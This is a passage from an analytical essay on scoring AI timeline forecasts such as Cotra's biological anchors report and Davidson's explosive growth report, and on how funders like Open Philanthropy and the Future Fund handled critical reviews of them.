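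Current figures are consistent with this. The world economy is growing at about 2% to 3% a year, and AI has had no visible effect on the scale of Cotra's definition. Events up to 2026 could not have shown a median of 2050 to be wrong anyway, since that median puts half the probability after 2050.

Growth figures are a poor test of her milestone, though, because slow adoption could keep growth low for years after the milestone was reached. Growth of 25% would be strong evidence that transformative AI had arrived, but growth of 3% is only moderate evidence that it hasn't.

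The defence also doesn't address the model's inputs. Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress whichever milestone she had in mind, and correcting the rate gives an earlier date for that milestone. Someone who accepts the measured rates and still expects transformative AI in 2050 has to believe that progress will slow sharply, that her compute requirement was too low, or that something other than computation will cause the delay. Each is possible, but none is the argument in her report, so if transformative AI does arrive in 2050, her date will have been right because two errors cancelled out.

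Cotra moved her forecast to 2040 in 2022, but she also broadened the milestone, so the change doesn't show whether her 2020 forecast was accurate. Anyone scoring that forecast, or comparing it with AI 2027's date for automating programmers, should use the 2020 definition.

### What reviewers can score now

Reviewers can already score the inputs that describe the supply of computation: spending on the largest training runs, hardware prices and, less precisely, algorithmic progress. They can also score intermediate predictions about benchmarks, time horizons and revenue. Cotra's report does well on spending and hardware prices but badly on algorithmic progress. AI 2027 contains many more predictions that reviewers can check, which is one reason they can say much more about its accuracy after 18 months than about the accuracy of Cotra's report after six years.

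The compute requirement matters most but is much harder to score, because nobody can measure how much computation a transformative model needs until somebody has built one. Reviewers can still watch what happens as developers pass each anchor. If effective compute started at GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grew at the rate Epoch AI measured, it passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 in about 2025. It would pass the short-horizon median of 10^31 in about 2028 and the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 in about 2031.

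If developers pass those levels and AI still can't transform the economy, the lower anchors become less plausible. Each anchor is a wide distribution, so passing its median rules out only part of the distribution. Reviewers would also have to decide whether the models were the kind Cotra had in mind, since a company could use that much computation on a model that was never likely to transform the economy.

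Some other parts of the reports, such as the time horizon or coding uplift that AI needs to replace a company's programmers, will stay untested until the milestone arrives. Accuracy on short-term questions is weak evidence of who is right about these parts. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about existential risk. The tournament's resolved questions covered many subjects besides AI, so accuracy on AI questions alone might be more informative. But Epoch AI's survey found no clear advantage on AI questions for people with either early or late timelines.

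Reviewers can also learn much more if a single forecast event happens than if it doesn't. One tournament question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome 99% and the experts 91%, a difference too small to show which group understood AI better.

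## Weighing reviews that disagree

A funder that relies on a timeline report has to decide what to do when reviewers reject the report's argument, usually long before events can show who was right. How to handle such disagreement became a public dispute in September 2022, after a second funder had drawn on Open Philanthropy's reports.

The second funder was the Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed the Fund's views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who had prompted Davidson's semi-informative priors report, gave AGI a 20% chance by 2043. Anyone who moved that figure to 10% or 45% would win $500,000. He cited Cotra's report and both of Davidson's 2021 reports, and said better answers could change how the Fund spent hundreds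 of millions of dollars.

### The exchange between nostalgebraist and Davidson

Beckstead asked readers what might stop the contest from attracting entries that would change the Fund's mind. Nostalgebraist, the blogger who had criticised Cotra's reliance on Moore's law, replied that the Fund should first explain why Open Philanthropy's existing reviews hadn't changed it. Karnofsky had written that his main hypothesis, that this could be the most important century in history, "seems to have survived" the reviews, and that he believed it more strongly than before. But nostalgebraist considered all three reviews of the semi-informative priors report strongly negative, and also two of the five reviews of the final version of the explosive growth report.

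| Reviewer of the explosive growth report | Background | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Jones | Academic economist | 30% growth is "very unlikely" |
| Dietrich Vollrath | Academic economist | The probability is "Like 0% low" |
| Paul Gaggl | Academic economist | High growth is possible but may not last |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Future Fund researcher by 2022 | Little to dispute |
| Ege Erdil | Forecaster on Metaculus | Little to dispute |

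Davidson estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would drive explosive growth this century. He answered nostalgebraist two days later, noting that he had published a response to every review and asking what further explanation was needed. He agreed that Jones and Vollrath thought explosive growth much less likely than he did, but he said the quotations made the reviews look more hostile than they were. Jones, for example, had called the report balanced and admirably clear. Davidson thought this made it less likely that he had missed a major consideration, and that the remaining disagreement was with experts whose reasons he understood and could answer.

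Davidson was right that he had answered his reviewers, but this only partly addressed Nostalgebraist's complaint. Nostalgebraist wanted to know why the grantmakers were unmoved, and Davidson could explain only his own views. Praise for the report's clarity doesn't make its conclusion more likely, especially when the reviewer rejects that conclusion. Davidson's exchange with Jones records a concession about past growth rates, but not how much it changed Davidson's probability.

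### What the economists objected to

Jones began by calculating that 30% annual growth would double income per person about every two and a half years and raise it roughly a thousandfold in 25. American incomes are now about 100 times the level needed to avoid starvation, so he calculated that a thousandfold rise would require ten times all the material progress in history. Davidson replied that much early progress had gone into supporting more people instead of making each person richer. He preferred to say that ten years of 30% growth would match the past century's progress, which is still extreme.

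Jones also doubted that people could replace equipment and infrastructure so quickly, or that they would want to. Airlines and pilots, for instance, would try to block a technology that made planes worthless. Most people live in countries that haven't managed to adopt existing technology. Davidson accepted that politics could cause long delays. But he expected that if one region let AI and robots automate its economy, it would grow so fast that other regions would copy it or become a small part of the world economy.

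Davidson then suggested a way the world economy could grow quickly with few new inventions. World output was about $10,000 per person, so if AI let everyone consume as much as people who spend $1 million a year, output would rise a hundredfold. Doing this in 18 years would take 30% annual growth. Jones objected that this mostly described poor countries catching up, and he saw no argument that AI would solve the corruption, conflict and weak property rights that hold them back. Davidson answered that a shortage of skilled workers also keeps countries poor, and that AI could supply the skills.

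They came closest to a measurable disagreement over bottlenecks. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of the economy's tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold rise. His result follows from a standard economic formula:

increase in output = (1 − s)^(1/ρ)

Here, s is the share of tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive. ρ describes how well people can substitute plentiful things for scarce ones, and a more negative value means scarce things hold the economy back more. Davidson used −0.5, which gives 0.5^(−2), or 4. Jones didn't show his working, but his 50% would require a ρ of about −1.7 in the same formula. The table applies both values to larger shares of tasks and shows how long 30% annual growth would take to produce each increase.

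| Share of tasks automated | Increase with Davidson's ρ | Years of 30% growth | Increase with ρ = −1.7 | Years of 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 |
| 90% | 100 times | 18 | 3.9 times | 5 |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 35 | 15 times | 10 |

(The formula leaves out workers who move to the remaining tasks, and any new products that AI invents.)

If half of tasks are automated, explosive growth lasts no more than a few years under either value. If nearly all of them are, it can last about a decade even under the pessimistic value. The two men therefore disagreed both about how much AI could automate and about how much the remaining tasks would slow the economy. Jones doubted AI would ever automate everything, and even if it did, he saw limits to what extra machines could achieve. More self-driving cars wouldn't make a journey faster, and an AI scientist might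 have to wait years for someone to build a bigger particle collider.

By the end of the exchange, Jones said that 30% growth seemed "more plausible" if it lasted only for a limited period, such as a decade. Gaggl also doubted how long it could last. Davidson's definition requires only that growth pass 30% a year before 2100, so someone could share much of their scepticism and still accept his conclusion. Vollrath's objection is harder to reconcile with that conclusion, because he expected limits on output and demand to "bind and bite very hard" if productivity grew that fast.

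### Expertise and ties

All three academic economists had doubts, while the other two reviewers had hardly any. Davidson had found the same scepticism among experts more widely. His report, published by Open Philanthropy, describes a survey about economic growth up to 2100 in which every expert was at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. Davidson cautioned against relying on the survey too heavily because the experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, saw only twentieth-century growth figures, and were not asked about AI or explosive growth.

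Those are fair criticisms of the survey, but they don't apply to Jones, Vollrath and Gaggl, who had read Davidson's whole argument. Their doubts should count for more than the survey, especially on bottlenecks and demand, which economists study. Jones also wrote in 2021 that machine learning was nowhere close to taking over general cognitive functions, but he had no special authority on that point, and AI has advanced enormously since. This weakens his case that AI can't do most tasks, but not his case about the tasks that remain.

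Funders can also cite an economist's model without the economist's opinion of it. The Future Fund's announcement cites a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues to support the claim that AI could raise growth well above 10% a year. Jones, who co-wrote the paper, told Davidson that it sets out reasons to be sceptical. A model can show that growth would explode under certain conditions even if its author doubts those conditions will hold.

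The two favourable reviewers had closer ties to the funders, at least later on. Aschenbrenner joined the Future Fund and helped write the prize announcement. Erdil later wrote *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) with Tamay Besiroglu, and they thank Davidson for feedback and Open Philanthropy for support. These ties don't show that either review was biased, because people who find an argument convincing often go on to work on it. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from someone with no stake in the field.

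Another problem with counting verdicts is that some reviewers read earlier drafts. Open Philanthropy warns that Davidson changed the report significantly after some of the reviews. Nostalgebraist avoided this problem by counting only people who had read the final version, but that left out four reviewers, including Anton Korinek, who studies the economics of AI.

### Rival numbers and the direction of an objection

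Greg Colbourn, another commenter on the prize announcement, wasn't impressed by the critical reviews. The reviewers of the semi-informative priors report had criticised the model without offering a different answer, and Jones had appealed to his intuitions and admitted he might be wrong. Colbourn thought someone should be able to make a better case for lowering the Fund's probabilities, though he believed the true probabilities were higher. A third commenter quoted Colbourn's reply and said that nostalgebraist's claims were too strong for the evidence.

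Numerical probabilities make a disagreement easier to use. "Very unlikely" could mean 10% or 0.1%, and a funder might act on the first but not the second. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, two debaters give their probabilities that widespread automation by AI would lead to at least a decade of explosive growth. The supporter says 65% and the sceptic says 10% to 20%. Davidson's figure of at least 10% isn't directly comparable, because it also accounts for the chance that such AI never arrives. Saying only that the sceptic and Vollrath both doubted explosive growth would hide how far the sceptic's estimate is from Vollrath's zero.

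A funder that listens only to people with rival estimates will miss objections to the method. The Future Fund said dissenting experts would be more persuasive if they seemed comfortable with subjective probabilities. Halpern rejected the use of a single probability, so he would have done badly by that standard. A critic like him couldn't easily win the largest prizes, which required changing the Fund's estimates, although the Fund also offered $200,000 for an outstanding critique that left them unchanged.

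Funders also need to ask which of their beliefs an objection affects. If Vollrath is right, Cotra's version of transformative AI will almost certainly never arrive, because she defined it by its effect on growth. But AGI could still arrive by 2043 and have a smaller effect on the economy. People could also lose control of an AI system while the world economy grows at 3% a year. The economists' reviews therefore give the Future Fund more reason to doubt what it said about growth than to change its forecast for AGI.

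### Judging reviewers by their credentials

Grilo and Holm tried to assess the same body of work three months before nostalgebraist's comment. They looked only at the reviewers' jobs and qualifications, and concluded that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports Karnofsky used. Their method counted Vollrath's position as head of an economics department in favour of a report even though he rejected its main conclusion.

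They also combined a survey of AI researchers with Cotra's forecast and Davidson's semi-informative forecast, giving more weight to sources with narrower probability distributions. Cotra's report received 65% of the weight, the survey 30% and Davidson's report 5%. The reviewers' opinions didn't affect these weights. This method can also favour authors who understate their uncertainty, since an overconfident forecast has a narrow distribution.

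More usefully, they recommended that Karnofsky explain how much weight he gave each source and how he reached his final probabilities. If he had, readers could have seen how much his forecast depended on the reports that reviewers disliked, which would have answered part of nostalgebraist's question.

### Karnofsky's case for acting without a consensus

Karnofsky acknowledged that some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, but said that none of them seemed to contradict a clear expert consensus. That claim is hardest to defend for the explosive growth report, given the survey of growth experts. Karnofsky would have to argue, as Davidson did, that the experts hadn't considered advanced AI.

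He agreed with sceptics that the people discussing these questions were too few and too alike, but gave three reasons not to wait for a mature field of experts. One was that AI might arrive first. He compared the situation to discovering climate change when emissions had only just begun to rise and no climate scientists existed, and argued that waiting decades for a field to form would be a serious mistake.

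Another reason was that he hoped publicity would draw out critics. He based this on Cunningham's law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. His last reason came from his time at GiveWell, which recommends charities based on rigorous evidence. He thought that demanding that standard everywhere would rule out some of the best opportunities to do good, and that someone who always waits for consensus will never be among the first to act on an important problem.

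The argument about time is the strongest, because it applies even if the reports are mediocre. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal's critique of AI 2027, adds that preparing too late for mass unemployment or new weapons could do much more harm than preparing too early. A reader who gives equal weight to Davidson's 10% and Vollrath's zero gets 5%, which could still justify a good deal of preparation that takes few resources.

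Cunningham's law works only if critics think it is worth replying. Nostalgebraist argued that the experts who found the whole subject silly would have the lowest opinion of the Fund's reasoning and disagree with it on so many points that they wouldn't know where to start. They had also seen earlier criticism have no obvious effect. If such people stay away, the lack of a devastating rebuttal is weak evidence that none is possible.

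As a partial remedy, the Future Fund planned to let a panel of superforecasters award prizes to entries that the Fund's own judges had passed over. The plan was never tested, because FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Fund's staff resigned before the contest closed. Beckstead told entrants that the prizes would probably never be paid and suggested they enter Open Philanthropy's contest instead.

That contest received 135 entries. Schukraft also announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which he described as the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. When a reader of *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* asked for a broader panel of judges, an organiser admitted worrying about groupthink. The organiser expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic outlook, and feared the judges might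 not recognise an excellent entry from someone who didn't.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still recommends the explosive growth report. In *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, it also directs readers to the economists' reviews, which include objections to the report.

### The quarrel over titotal's title

Critics outside a commissioned review can choose their own tone, and that tone can distract from their arguments. After titotal (2025) published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, some readers argued about the word "bad". Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thanked titotal for the substance but said the title would have conveyed strong disagreement without that word.

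One commenter thought this was a double standard. AI 2027 had used vivid storytelling and a large publicity campaign to get people to take short timelines seriously, and the commenter doubted that Mowshowitz had objected to that. Someone who had worked on AI 2027 replied that its authors had first invited extensive technical criticism and done nothing as crude as calling an opponent's work bad in a headline. Another reader would have preferred a title that made a specific accusation, such as that the graphs were made up. That title would have been less accurate, because the graphs were only a small part of the critique.

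One commenter said that a rule against harsh titles might keep arguments civil but could also discourage outsiders from criticising work that insiders admire. The commenter supported the rule, without much enthusiasm for applying it here. The title had no bearing on whether the code contained a bug, and Lifland and his colleagues still corrected the model.

Readers should be just as careful with politeness, because commissioned reviewers often begin with praise, as Jones did, and an author can easily mistake this courtesy for partial agreement.

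### Whether the reports shaped Open Philanthropy's grants

*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad forecasts determine how it spent its money. Yudkowsky pointed to Cotra's median of 30 years and Carlsmith's estimate of about a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe. He recalled staff telling him that the views in these reports would determine whether MIRI, where he works, received funding. He asked for evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had controlled substantial funding before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He didn't count evidence that Open Philanthropy had merely tolerated such people.

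One commenter, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, accepted much of his description and agreed that Open Philanthropy's view in about 2020 could fairly be summarised as a median timeline of 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. But the commenter didn't think this view had much effect on grants for technical research, because funders concentrate on cases where AI comes early and their help matters most. Open Philanthropy staff had once refused to tell the centre their opinion on a question, to avoid influencing its researchers.

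Another commenter went further and said that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety was aimed at scenarios with earlier dates and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. As evidence, the commenter quoted Karnofsky's 2016 statement that he wouldn't give AI such a high priority without at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. If the staff had assumed that AI was more than 30 years away, they would have made very different grants.

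Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who tells the passengers it has a 10% chance of sinking within a week. People may then stop heading for the lifeboats, even if the expert recommends precautions. He also thought that researchers knew what their funder wanted to hear, and that the resulting papers often did more harm than good.

The 2016 statement is good evidence that Open Philanthropy based its priorities more on the chance of early AI than on the median. It may also help explain why the reviews changed so little. Karnofsky held this view years before the reports existed, and their estimates for 2036, 18% from Cotra and 8% from Davidson, were close enough to his 10% threshold that he had no need to revise it. A reviewer would have had to argue for a far lower probability to change the decision. But the statement doesn't show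 how the published medians affected other people, or which projects researchers thought they could get funded. Most of the other evidence came from people's memories, and nobody in the discussion checked which grants would have been different.

The commenters also disagreed about how much weight to give a weak argument when nobody has a better one. The commenter from the funded research centre called the biological anchors method "kind of a crazy argument" in absolute terms, but still the best available. Another replied that spelling out an unlikely hypothesis in detail doesn't make it more likely, so it shouldn't change anyone's forecast much. The first commenter answered that most people had started with only vague opinions about AI timelines, so even an unreliable estimate could reasonably change their views a lot, but that they should still look for other arguments and avoid actions that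 would do serious harm if the estimate were wrong.

Kokotajlo confirmed in the same discussion that he saw his own work on short timelines as building on Cotra's. Yudkowsky said he might not have objected if Open Philanthropy had presented her report as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on. He thought his 2021 critique had barely affected the organisation, and he hadn't tried harder to persuade it because he had expected this. Cotra shortened her median timeline by ten years within nine months of his essay, but gave other reasons for the change.
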